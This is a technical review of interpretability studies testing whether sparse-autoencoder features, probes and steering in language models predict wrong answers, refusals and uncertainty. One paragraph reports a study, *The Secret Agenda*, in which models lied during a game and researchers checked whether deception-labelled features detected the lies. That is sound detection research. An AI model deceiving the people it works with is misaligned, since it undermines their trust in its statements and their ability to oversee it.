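Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features while the model was running, which is known as steering. They added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$$

They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. The SAE came from the base version. On 100 questions about unknown names, raising the unfamiliar-name feature brought the refusal rate close to 100%. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply.

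Raising the familiar-name feature had a smaller effect, reducing refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the feature was raised. Anthropic has described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known names suppress a default refusal.

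The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 retrieves tokens such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The later heads pay less attention to unknown names than to known ones. Raising the unfamiliar-name feature reduced their attention to known names, and raising the familiar-name feature increased their attention to unknown ones.

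Ferrando and colleagues compared each effect with those of ten random features to check whether any large change would have done the same. The unfamiliar-name feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unfamiliar-name feature in Gemma 2 9B had a larger effect than nine of the ten.

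This suggests that the feature could predict mistakes because, when it is active, the model retrieves less about the name and has to guess. But the steering was very strong, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550 in the refusal tests, about twice the length of the residual stream. Che and Li measured the unfamiliar-name feature on 400 new questions about unknown names and found a median score of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7, before the SAE sets low values to zero. Steering with $\alpha = 400$ raised the score to about 118.

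At that strength, Che and Li reproduced the main effect, with refusals rising from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues' method, which searches for stock phrases, would have counted 92% of the same answers as refusals. Che and Li then set the feature to a fixed value at only the last token of the name. A high but natural value of 15.5 raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), and a value of 118 raised them by 12 points.

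They also paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model declined the questions about unknown names 27.7 points more often. Copying the unfamiliar-name feature's value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced only 12% of that difference, and the interval included zero. The feature may therefore contribute slightly to ordinary refusals, but most of the difference comes from elsewhere in the model.

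Che and Li also asked 500 questions twice, once with a common name and once with a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Using the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the familiar-name feature's value. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name into the question with the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points.

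So the feature rises with accuracy but doesn't cause it. It can still serve as a warning, because a predictor of mistakes doesn't need to cause them, but this does mean that a dramatic steering result is poor evidence that a feature is a good predictor. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in one model's residual stream that separated invented names from real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, yet steering with it hardly affected refusals. The direction that controlled refusals was a weak detector. The gap between detection and control held across four models. A replication on Qwen3.6-27B likewise found that steering a single feature didn't improve calibration.

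### The "unknown" feature

The second experiment tests more directly whether a feature predicts wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked chat models questions about the same kinds of names and removed every refusal, leaving only right and wrong answers. For Gemma 2B IT, they used an SAE at layer 13 of 18 and measured its features at the last token before the answer. By then the model has read the whole question, so the measurement can reflect the specific fact requested.

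They ranked the features by a t-statistic, which compares a feature's mean activation before right answers, $m_R$, with its mean before wrong answers, $m_W$:

$$|t| = \frac{|m_R - m_W|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{v_R}{n_R} + \dfrac{v_W}{n_W}}}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the activations in each group and $n$ is the number of answers. As before, they chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the kinds of name, this time films, cities and songs. They selected it on half of the data, set a threshold on 10%, and tested it on the remaining 40%.

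A weak predictor can have a large t-statistic, because the t-statistic grows with the number of answers. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, a difference in mean activation of a fifth of a standard deviation gives a highly significant t-statistic of about 4.5, but an AUROC of only 0.56 if the activations follow a bell curve. The AUROC of 0.732 that Ferrando and colleagues measured on fresh answers is therefore more informative than a t-statistic. They also report an F1 score of 72 out of 100, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors caught. This score is harder to interpret without knowing how many answers were wrong. If half were, flagging every answer would score 67.

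Ferrando and colleagues examined the feature's meaning only after choosing it. The passages that activated it most included the reports of an unexplained fire and an undisclosed medical condition, one about a shooting "for reasons unknown", and one about a video game whose platforms were still "TBA". The tokens it promoted also related to things being unknown. In the larger Gemma 2 9B IT, they found features whose activation differed similarly between right and wrong answers.

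Differences in difficulty between questions could also explain part of the AUROC. For example, a model is more likely to know which country a city is in than its elevation. A feature that responded to questions with numerical answers would be active for the running times of films, the populations of cities and the release years of songs, so it could pass the test on all three kinds of name. The passages about missing information make this unlikely to be the full explanation, but comparing right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, such as who directed a film, would be a better test. Ferrando and colleagues also didn't test whether the feature predicts errors better when combined with output confidence than output confidence does alone.

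### What a fitting description adds

The experiment supports some link between a feature's meaning and the model's errors. Few of an SAE's thousands of features are about undisclosed facts, yet the one that best predicted the errors was among them.

Features chosen this way may not match the task they were chosen for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) picked the most predictive feature for each of many text-classification tasks and had a language model describe it. Some descriptions fitted the task, such as "references to female individuals" for a feature that helped tell whether a historical figure was male. Other descriptions were wrong, and some features seemed unrelated to their task. People can also accept fairly loose matches, such as "Platforms TBA" for a model's lack of knowledge about a film.

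But even a perfect match wouldn't show that a feature chosen by its label would predict errors as well. The experiment found that a very good predictor was about missing information, but searching by label only works if features about missing information tend to be good predictors. Suppose an SAE has 20 features with labels like "unknown" or "undisclosed", of which one has an AUROC of 0.73 and the other 19 are no better than guessing. Ranking all the SAE's features by their link to errors could find the good one, and its label would then seem to confirm that such labels identify good predictors. But picking one of the 20 at random would give an average AUROC of only 0.51.

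### Medical questions

A hackathon team tried both approaches on medical questions, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Goodfire's SAE for layer 19. Goodfire is an interpretability company that supplies a label for each feature. Here too, the team chose features by their link to the model's performance and read the labels afterwards.

In one test, the model had to judge whether a student's proposed answer to a multiple-choice question was right. The team trained four kinds of classifier on the feature activations from 1,623 of these cases, half of which the model had got wrong. On 406 new cases, all four were about 60% accurate, which is better than guessing but too weak for medical use. One of the most useful features was mostly active when the model knew the answer. It was labelled "The model should not recommend technological or medical interventions", so searching the labels for "uncertainty"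 would not have found it.

The other test followed Ferrando and colleagues' first experiment. The team asked the model two questions about each disease in a medical database and had GPT-4o mark the answers. They kept about 2,550 diseases for which the model got both answers right (known) or both wrong (unknown). This time no feature fired almost exclusively on unknown diseases. Among features not tied to a narrow topic, those that fired most selectively on unknown diseases had labels such as "The assistant needs clarification" and "Nonsensical or potentially harmful input requiring clarification or rejection".

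The features with these labels stood out most clearly when the team asked about diseases that don't exist. An invented disease is an odd input as well as an unknown one. A warning based on these features that works mainly on invented diseases would miss the more dangerous case, where a patient asks about a real disease and the model has its facts wrong. Another feature that was more common for unknown diseases was labelled "Explanations of rare genetic disorders", so it predicts ignorance from the subject of the question.

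The set-up may partly explain the weak separation. Goodfire's service returned only the 100 most active features for each question, from a single layer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues searched every layer. Two questions are also a crude test of whether a model knows a disease.

The team also tried steering. The baseline rate of false answers was 26%. Raising a feature labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures" reduced it by about 6% at one strength, but lower strengths increased it to as much as 75%. Raising the feature about not recommending interventions only made the model worse. Because the effects were so erratic, the one improvement could easily be due to chance.

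### Features chosen by label alone

No published study appears to have chosen features only because their labels mention uncertainty or ignorance, and then measured how well they predict wrong answers. *Position* (2025), an essay on the uses of SAEs, argues that SAEs are better at discovering concepts not specified in advance than at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, which may help explain the gap. Choosing a feature by its link to errors is a discovery task, while searching the labels for "uncertainty" starts from a known concept, the kind of task where SAEs have done badly against simpler methods.

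The closest test concerns deception. For *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had models play a game in which they had a reason to lie, and checked features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. The other labels may still accurately describe text about deception, because a model can lie without writing about lying, just as it can get a fact wrong without writing about doubt.

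Labels work better when the task is to classify the text itself. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Goodfire's labels, which were written from chat conversations, to find documents with particular properties. Features from a 70-billion-parameter model did this more accurately than features from an 8-billion-parameter one when the documents resembled the SAE's training data, and about equally well otherwise. A reader can see these properties in the document, but usually can't tell from the text whether the model is about to make a mistake.

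For steering, measuring a feature's effect has proved more reliable than trusting its label. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, took its list of concepts from Neuronpedia's labels and found that the matching features did worse than simple baselines. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept only the features with a strong measured effect on the model's output, and the SAE scores nearly tripled. Most features were good at either responding to a concept in the text or producing it in the output, but not both.

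A direct test of uncertainty labels would take little effort. Researchers would list every feature whose label matches a set of words fixed in advance, run the model on questions with known answers, and report each feature's AUROC. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error for a feature no better than guessing is about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish such a feature from one like Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature.

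## Does a "refusal" or "I don't know" feature register ignorance, or only the wording of a refusal?

A feature that is active before a chat model replies that it doesn't know might track a gap in the model's knowledge, or it might track only the wording of the reply. The difference matters when the model lacks the knowledge but answers anyway, because only a feature that tracked the gap would be active before those mistakes.

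### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, comes to answer or decline a question. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. This is a related network whose features stand in for the neurons inside the model's layers, and it let them estimate how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. They labelled the features by reading text that activates them, and only then tested the effects of changing those features.

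When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of him. The apology came from a group of features labelled "can't answer". In other text, these features are active when an assistant lacks information or disputes the premise of a question. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activate the group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

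The default depends on the chat format. The same model wrote "Pickleball" when given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to later training, which discourages the model from guessing when it acts as an assistant.

Raising the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Lowering them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words like "Underspecified". But raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes that worked were large compared with the features' natural activations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism. The evidence comes from a few selected prompts, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they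 tried.

One of their examples shows how the mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly. Lowering their activation far enough made the model decline.

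Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit this example. The model chose a paper from Karpathy's field, so it seems to have had some information about him, but not the fact needed to answer the question.

The "known answer" features were active even when the model didn't know the answer, so it is more accurate to say that they respond to familiarity. They suppress the "can't answer" features, which will therefore tend to be weak when the model makes a mistake about a familiar name. When the "can't answer" features are strong, the model usually declines to answer, so there is no wrong answer to detect. Intermediate strengths might still be useful, since the "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy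 than for Jordan, but testing this would require many answers graded for correctness.

### Questions that separate ignorance from recency

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusals and mistakes on a larger scale, using a set of 784 questions called ConfabQA. The set addresses a problem with tests that compare easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended. A model gets most of the easy questions right and most of the later ones wrong, so a classifier that only responds to "2025" in the question can seem to detect ignorance.

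ConfabQA's questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. It has 143 well-known questions, 488 about events after the training cutoff, and 153 obscure ones. The answers to the obscure questions were probably in the training data, but Kazei expected the models to get many of them wrong. One of these is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger).

The main model studied was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It also graded its own answers, with the correct answer provided for each.

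| Questions | Right | Refused | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff. The model declined none of the questions about earlier events, though it got 156 of them wrong. If missing knowledge caused the refusals, the model should have declined at least some of the obscure questions. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date triggered the refusals, since nearly all the later questions name a year. Even on the later questions, the model answered wrongly more often than it declined.

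Some of the refusals were themselves wrong answers. For example, when asked about the Treasury Secretary in January 2025, the model replied that there was none. A second marker, Google's Gemini with web search, agreed with 87% of the original marks but counted 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. Almost all of these replies opened with some version of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The category "refusal" therefore partly reflects phrasing.

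ConfabQA's answer key has errors. An automated check flagged 22 of the 400 later questions it covered as having a wrong answer or a false premise. According to the dataset's dates, 107 of the "after the cutoff" questions are about events slightly before it. An error in the key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, but it doesn't affect whether the model declined.

### What the question alone can predict

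To find out what the model's activations add, Kazei trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. He compared them with four classifiers that had no access to the model. The first used the words in the question, and the second used simple properties such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added both the subject area and the category (well known, obscure or after the cutoff).

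| What the classifier predicts | Best without the model | Probe | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff only | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Right or not, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

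The activations clearly indicated when the model was about to decline. The second row matters most because it compares refusals only with wrong answers to other questions about recent events, so recency alone can't explain the result. But for predicting whether an answer would be right, the activations added little to the information already in the question's wording and category. Predictions from the activations were 82% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier that had no access to the model.

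This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the category is a person's estimate of difficulty that a real system wouldn't have. But Kazei also reports each probe at its best layer, which favours the probe. With shuffled marks, that choice alone gave the probe an average advantage of 0.6 points.

### Features for the wording of a refusal

Kazei then looked for the refusal signal in a published SAE with 32,768 features. He ranked features by how well they matched the probe's direction and by how much their activation differed between refusals and wrong answers. Only afterwards did he interpret them, using the words they promote and the questions that activate them most. He therefore selected features by whether the model declined to answer, rather than by whether it was wrong.

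The signal turned out to be spread over several features that resemble styles of speech:

- A hedging feature was active before 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers.
- A feature for official language, promoting words such as "hereby" and "pursuant", was active before 97% of refusals and 40% of wrong answers.
- A feature for the opening word "As" was active before every refusal and 49% of wrong answers.
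- A feature for apologies such as "Sorry" was active before 97% of refusals, although the model never actually apologised in them.

The model failed to give the right answer in both groups, so a feature that registered ignorance should have been active about equally often in each. The hedging feature comes closest to what someone might label "uncertainty", but it was inactive before 88% of the wrong answers. It may not track the decision to decline either, because the questions that activated it most were about recent prizes, so it could be responding to the date.

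Kazei tested the opener feature more directly by steering the model on 30 questions it had got wrong, adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. At a strength of 200, none of the answers changed to open with a refusal. At 400, 11 did, and at 750, all 30 did. A strength of 750 is slightly less than half the typical length of the residual stream vector.

However, only 30% of the complete answers at that strength were refusals. In the rest, the model began with the opening words of a refusal but then answered the question. Kazei also forced the model to start with "As", without changing its activations, and got refusals in 37% of cases. Thirty questions are too few to distinguish these rates. The feature seems to determine the first word of the answer, and the model then continues from that word.

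In one example from a similar test, steering along the probe's direction changed the model's answer but did not correct it. The model had named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*. After steering, it began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director. Steering the opposite way, by lowering the opener feature, didn't uncover hidden knowledge either. It turned 70% of a set of refusals into wrong answers, while a set of 30 right answers all stayed right.

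Kazei also searched for a feature that marked confabulation and found no single feature that did. The strongest candidate responded to words about winning awards. It was active before 22% of wrong answers, 1% of right ones and no refusals, but this was because the model was bad at questions about old Oscar winners, so the feature marked a difficult topic rather than confabulation itself.

The search covered a single SAE, which captured only about half the variance of the activations. It was also at the model's last layer, where the activations largely determine the next word, so one would expect to find features for wording there. Kazei's probe for right answers worked best at layer 18 of 28, and Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature also came from well before its model's last layer. An SAE at a middle layer of Qwen might therefore contain a better predictor of mistakes, although the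 probe results suggest that any signal is weak.

### Llama, Gemma and other question sets

Other models declined more often. Of the questions about later events that each model failed to answer correctly, Qwen declined 37%, Gemma 2 2B 55% and Llama 3.2 3B 97.5%. The published counts imply that Llama also declined about 25 of the 57 questions about earlier events that it failed, so it doesn't decline only when events are recent. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, Llama declined 63% of the questions and Qwen less than 2%.

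Llama's activations also contained more information than Qwen's about whether the model's answers were right. On balanced samples of right and wrong answers from PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's probe beat the best classifier without access to the model by 24.9 and 21.3 points. Qwen's margins were 4.4 and 9.6. Refusals counted as failures along with wrong answers, so Llama's probe might have been detecting refusals. When Kazei removed them, the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Llama's activations therefore separate right from wrong among the answers it gives, and this signal is distinct from the one for refusing.

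Training is a more likely cause of the gap than model size. Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size doesn't explain the gap. Meta's account of training Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. The training explanation is still a guess, because the model families differ in many other ways.

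Kazei also trained probes to detect right answers on ConfabQA, PopQA or TriviaQA and tested each probe on the other two datasets without retraining. The baseline here was to always guess the more common outcome in the test set.

| Model | Average margin on the same set | Average margin on another set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points |
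| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points |

Llama kept 81% of its margin, while the other two did worse than the simple guess. Gemma failed mainly on PopQA, where one transferred probe was right only 38% of the time. These figures measure accuracy at a fixed threshold, and the share of right answers varies a lot between the datasets, so a probe can fail this test and still rank the answers well.

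This test also counted refusals as failures, which qualifies Llama's success. About 500 of Llama's 544 failures on ConfabQA were refusals, so a probe trained there learns mainly to tell right answers from refusals. Some of what transferred may be a signal that Llama is about to refuse. Repeating the test without refusals would show how much.

### Is declining or answering the default?

Kazei describes Qwen as the reverse of Claude, which declines by default unless a familiar name suppresses the refusal. Qwen appears to answer by default, and a recent date sometimes triggers a refusal. He groups Llama with Claude because Llama declines so often.

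The two accounts use different evidence for what counts as a default. Lindsey and colleagues traced connections between features and found a group that is active unless something suppresses it. Kazei observed how often Qwen declined and looked for features that differed between refusals and wrong answers. His method compares activations at one layer, so it couldn't detect one feature suppressing another. Qwen might have a weak tendency to decline that is usually overridden by an answer. The opener feature's activity before half the wrong answers would fit that, but the feature could also have been active because an ordinary sentence could have started with "As".

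The questions differ too. Claude had no reason to recognise the name Michael Batkin, while ConfabQA's questions are mostly about real films, prizes and office-holders. On Anthropic's account, familiar subjects should suppress refusals even when the model doesn't know the specific fact. Qwen's wrong answers to obscure questions look like repeated instances of the Karpathy mistake, so they don't contradict that account. To compare the defaults directly, researchers would need to ask both models the same questions, including some about invented people.

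The feature dictionaries may also have affected the results. Kazei applied an SAE from the base version of Qwen, before chat training, to the chat version. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on ordinary pretraining text. Kazei's SAE could therefore be missing features that Qwen acquired during chat training, possibly including one that would have marked confabulation.

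In both accounts, a model can lack a fact without activating the features that lead to a refusal, and it is then likely to give a wrong answer. This matters more for predicting errors than the differences between the accounts.

### Ignorance and harm under one label

A label such as "refusal" can also cover two different reasons for declining. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, requests for dangerous information activate "harmful request" features, which are separate from the "can't answer" features. But both kinds of refusal often begin with "I apologize", so a labelling model given only the text around a feature's activations may have little basis for telling them apart.

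Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set has a question the model can't answer because it refers to something invented or unverifiable, a request it should decline as harmful or private, and an acceptable version of each. For example, a request for a phone number might name a person who doesn't exist or a real private individual. The team tested three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, along with versions they had trained further to decline both kinds of request.

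They worked with full activation vectors rather than SAE features. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the prompts the models declined and the matching prompts they answered. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). A probe trained only on harmful requests and their acceptable versions also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80–86% accuracy. When a probe was trained on the questions and tested on the requests, accuracy was only 58–63%, where guessing gives 50%.

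A feature that someone finds by studying harmful requests may therefore also fire when the model declines for lack of knowledge, and its activation alone doesn't show why the model declined. Son and colleagues found that the two directions were closest a quarter to halfway through the models, and that the component specific to knowledge refusals became distinct only in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions contrasted words such as "presently" with "illegal" and "privacy".

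They describe this as the model first committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason. But they kept only sets in which every model declined both problem prompts and answered both acceptable ones. Their data therefore include no cases where a model lacked an answer and gave one anyway, so they can't show whether the "knowledge" component would be active in such cases.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They took 11 groups of prompts that a model might decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In each group, they selected features that were active more often on prompts the model declined than on harmless ones it answered, then had a language model describe them. A small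 set of features recurred across the groups, but many others appeared in only one or a few.

When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the vague or unsupported requests, so those refusals did not depend entirely on the safety direction. Adding the direction for any group of refusals had much the same effect on how often the models declined, including on harmless prompts, but what they said depended on which direction was added. One direction made a model stress that it wasn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions led to talk of harm and illegality.

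The labelling model gave several of the shared features two different descriptions. It described them in terms of harm when given prompts from a collection of unsafe requests, and in terms of what the model under study was unable to do when given prompts from a broader collection. Someone who saw only the second description could easily choose such a feature to detect ignorance. A gate based on it might block a safe question about poisons that the model could answer correctly, yet let through a wrong answer about an Oscar winner.

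## Are a model's uncertainty and its mistakes carried by the same features?

A model can be unsure of a right answer and sure of a wrong one, so a feature that tracks its uncertainty may not track its mistakes. Patel and colleagues looked for both kinds of feature in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They concluded that uncertainty and error involve distinct sets of features, and that a small set linked to both predicts mistakes best. Their evidence is much better for this small set than for features linked to error alone.

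### Sorting answers by confidence and correctness

Patel and colleagues called an answer confident if the entropy of its option probabilities was in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it was in the highest quarter, and left out the middle half. For each feature, they then made two comparisons:

- **Uncertainty:** is the feature more active for uncertain right answers than for confident right answers?
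- **Error:** is it more active for confident wrong answers than for confident right answers?

A feature passed a comparison if the difference was in the expected direction and a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the activations, gave a p-value below 0.05. This sorted the features into three groups.

| Group | Passed for uncertainty | Passed for error | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
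| Uncertainty-only | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error-only | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Shared | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

Patel and colleagues call these groups "pure uncertainty", "pure incorrectness" and "confounded". They chose the features by outcome rather than by label, using half of MMLU's 14,042 test questions and keeping the other half for testing.

The links to uncertainty were far stronger than the links to error. For the best uncertainty-only features, found in the later layers, activations differed by more than six standard deviations between the two groups of answers. No feature in the other two feature groups reached a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 if activations follow a bell curve.

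### Removing the features

To find out what the features do, Patel and colleagues removed them at the last token of the prompt. This amounts to subtracting their contributions from the residual stream:

$$x \leftarrow x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features to remove. Everything else in the stream stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They tested up to five features per layer from each group, one at a time.

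Removing error-only features barely changed accuracy, lowering it by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the 137 features tested in Llama and 0.01 points for the 195 tested in Gemma. Miao and colleagues also found that removing single SAE features had a negligible effect on correctness.

Some uncertainty-only features strongly affected accuracy. Removing one from Llama's last layer cut accuracy by 10.2 points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.7 points. Patel and colleagues call this group "functionally essential", but 63 of the 160 they tested in Llama could each be removed without lowering accuracy. Removing all 63 together hardly changed accuracy and reduced mean entropy by 0.38.

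They removed each shared feature on its own and kept those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then removed all the kept features together on the held-out questions. As a control, they removed the same number of random features that had passed the same screen.

| Model | Features removed | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
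| Llama | 55 random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama | 55 shared | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma | 39 random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 39 shared | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The fall in entropy is large, and the comparison with random features shows that it is specific to the shared ones. The gains in accuracy are small. Gemma's is about 14 questions out of 7,021, which could easily be chance. Llama's is about 77 questions, and removing the same features also raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points on two other question sets, ARC-Challenge and RACE.

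Some of Llama's shared features must help it answer correctly. Patel and colleagues found that removing a shared feature lowered entropy for 86 of the 102, and that removing those 86 together cut accuracy by 10.8 points. Their conclusion that shared features harm the model's output therefore holds at most for the features that passed their stricter screen.

### Slightly more accurate, much more overconfident

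Lower entropy means higher confidence, and Llama's confidence rose far more than its accuracy. The paper gives no figure for this, but the calculation below, which is not in the paper, uses its averages to work out a minimum.

If a distribution has entropy $H$, measured with natural logarithms, its highest probability $p_{\max}$ satisfies

$$1 - p_{\max} \le \frac{H}{2 \ln 2}$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the model is certain of one option (both are 0) or evenly split between two (both are 0.5). Because the right-hand side is proportional to $H$, the inequality also holds for averages over many questions. After the removal, Llama's mean entropy was 0.205, so $1 - p_{\max}$ averaged at most 0.148. Its mean confidence was therefore at least 85%, which is at least 22 points above its accuracy of 63%.

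Finding the largest possible excess before the removal takes a different bound. For a given entropy, the top probability is highest when the other three options share the remainder equally. Writing $e$ for $1 - p_{\max}$, this gives

$$H \le -e \ln e - (1-e)\ln(1-e) + e \ln 3$$

This bound also holds for averages, because the right-hand side is a concave function of $e$. A mean entropy of 0.824 requires a mean $e$ of at least 0.244, so Llama's mean confidence was at most about 76%. Its accuracy was 62%, so it was overconfident by at most about 14 points. Removing the shared features therefore added at least 8 points of overconfidence while raising accuracy by 1.1 points.

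If the published entropies use base-2 logarithms instead, the excess was at most about 24 points before the removal and at least about 27 points after it, so the conclusion still holds by a smaller margin. For Gemma, the excess was at most 19 points before the removal and at least 12 points after it, so we can't tell whether it rose or fell.

### Three features as a gate

Patel and colleagues also used each group's activations to train classifiers that predict whether an answer was right. The best classifier, which the gate described earlier uses, takes three shared features from layer 18 of Llama's 32 layers. Its AUROC was 0.787, close to the 0.805 for output entropy. Classifiers trained on the error-only features stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

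The table below gives the gate's results at all five published thresholds. The last column follows from the published counts.

| Rule for answering | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy on withheld questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 100% | 61.9% | – |
| Estimate of at least 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% | 27% |
| Estimate of at least 0.4 | 76.8% | 71.0% | 32% |
| Estimate of at least 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% | 37% |
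| Estimate of at least 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% | 40% |
| Estimate of at least 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% | 43% |
| Model may choose "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.7% | – |

At the lowest threshold, the gate is quite selective, since Llama would have got only 27% of the withheld questions right, about the same as guessing among four options. At the highest threshold, it withholds roughly 1,750 right answers to block about 2,270 wrong ones.

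The estimates are also fairly well calibrated on new MMLU questions. Going by the counts, Llama was right 36% of the time when the classifier gave it a 30–40% chance of being right, 45% for estimates of 40–50%, 51% for 50–60% and 59% for 60–70%.

The gate beat the model's own choices about when to abstain, but by less than it appears from the largest figures. When Llama had "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91.2% of the questions and got 63.7% of those right. The gate with the closest coverage got 66.0% right. A gate based on output entropy would be a more important comparison, but the table doesn't include one. It would probably have done at least as well overall, since entropy had the higher AUROC.

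The test of the error-only features was also harder than it needed to be. Patel and colleagues selected these features because they separated confident mistakes from confident right answers, but the published AUROCs cover all the held-out questions, including those the model was unsure about. A test on confident answers alone would be more informative. Output entropy does little to separate right answers from wrong ones in that group, and semantic entropy has the same weakness, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample.

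### Are the three groups really separate?

Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, as they acknowledge. If 10,000 features were active often enough to test and none were linked to error, about 250 would still show a difference in the expected direction in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The study found 255 error-only features in Llama. The 10,000 is only an illustration, but removing these features had no effect and they failed to predict errors on new questions, as would be expected of chance findings.

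The groups also depend on how the study separated confident answers from uncertain ones. When Patel and colleagues split the answers at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, many features changed group.

| Group | Share staying in the group, Llama | Share staying in the group, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty-only | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Error-only | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Shared | 90.2% | 63.1% |

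Only about 19 of Llama's 255 error-only features kept that status. Most of the others became shared features, which suggests that the original test missed their weak link to uncertainty. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter split isolates the purest error features. But failing a significance test doesn't show that a link is absent. A feature with p-values of 0.04 for error and 0.06 for uncertainty would count as error-only, though its two links are about equally strong.

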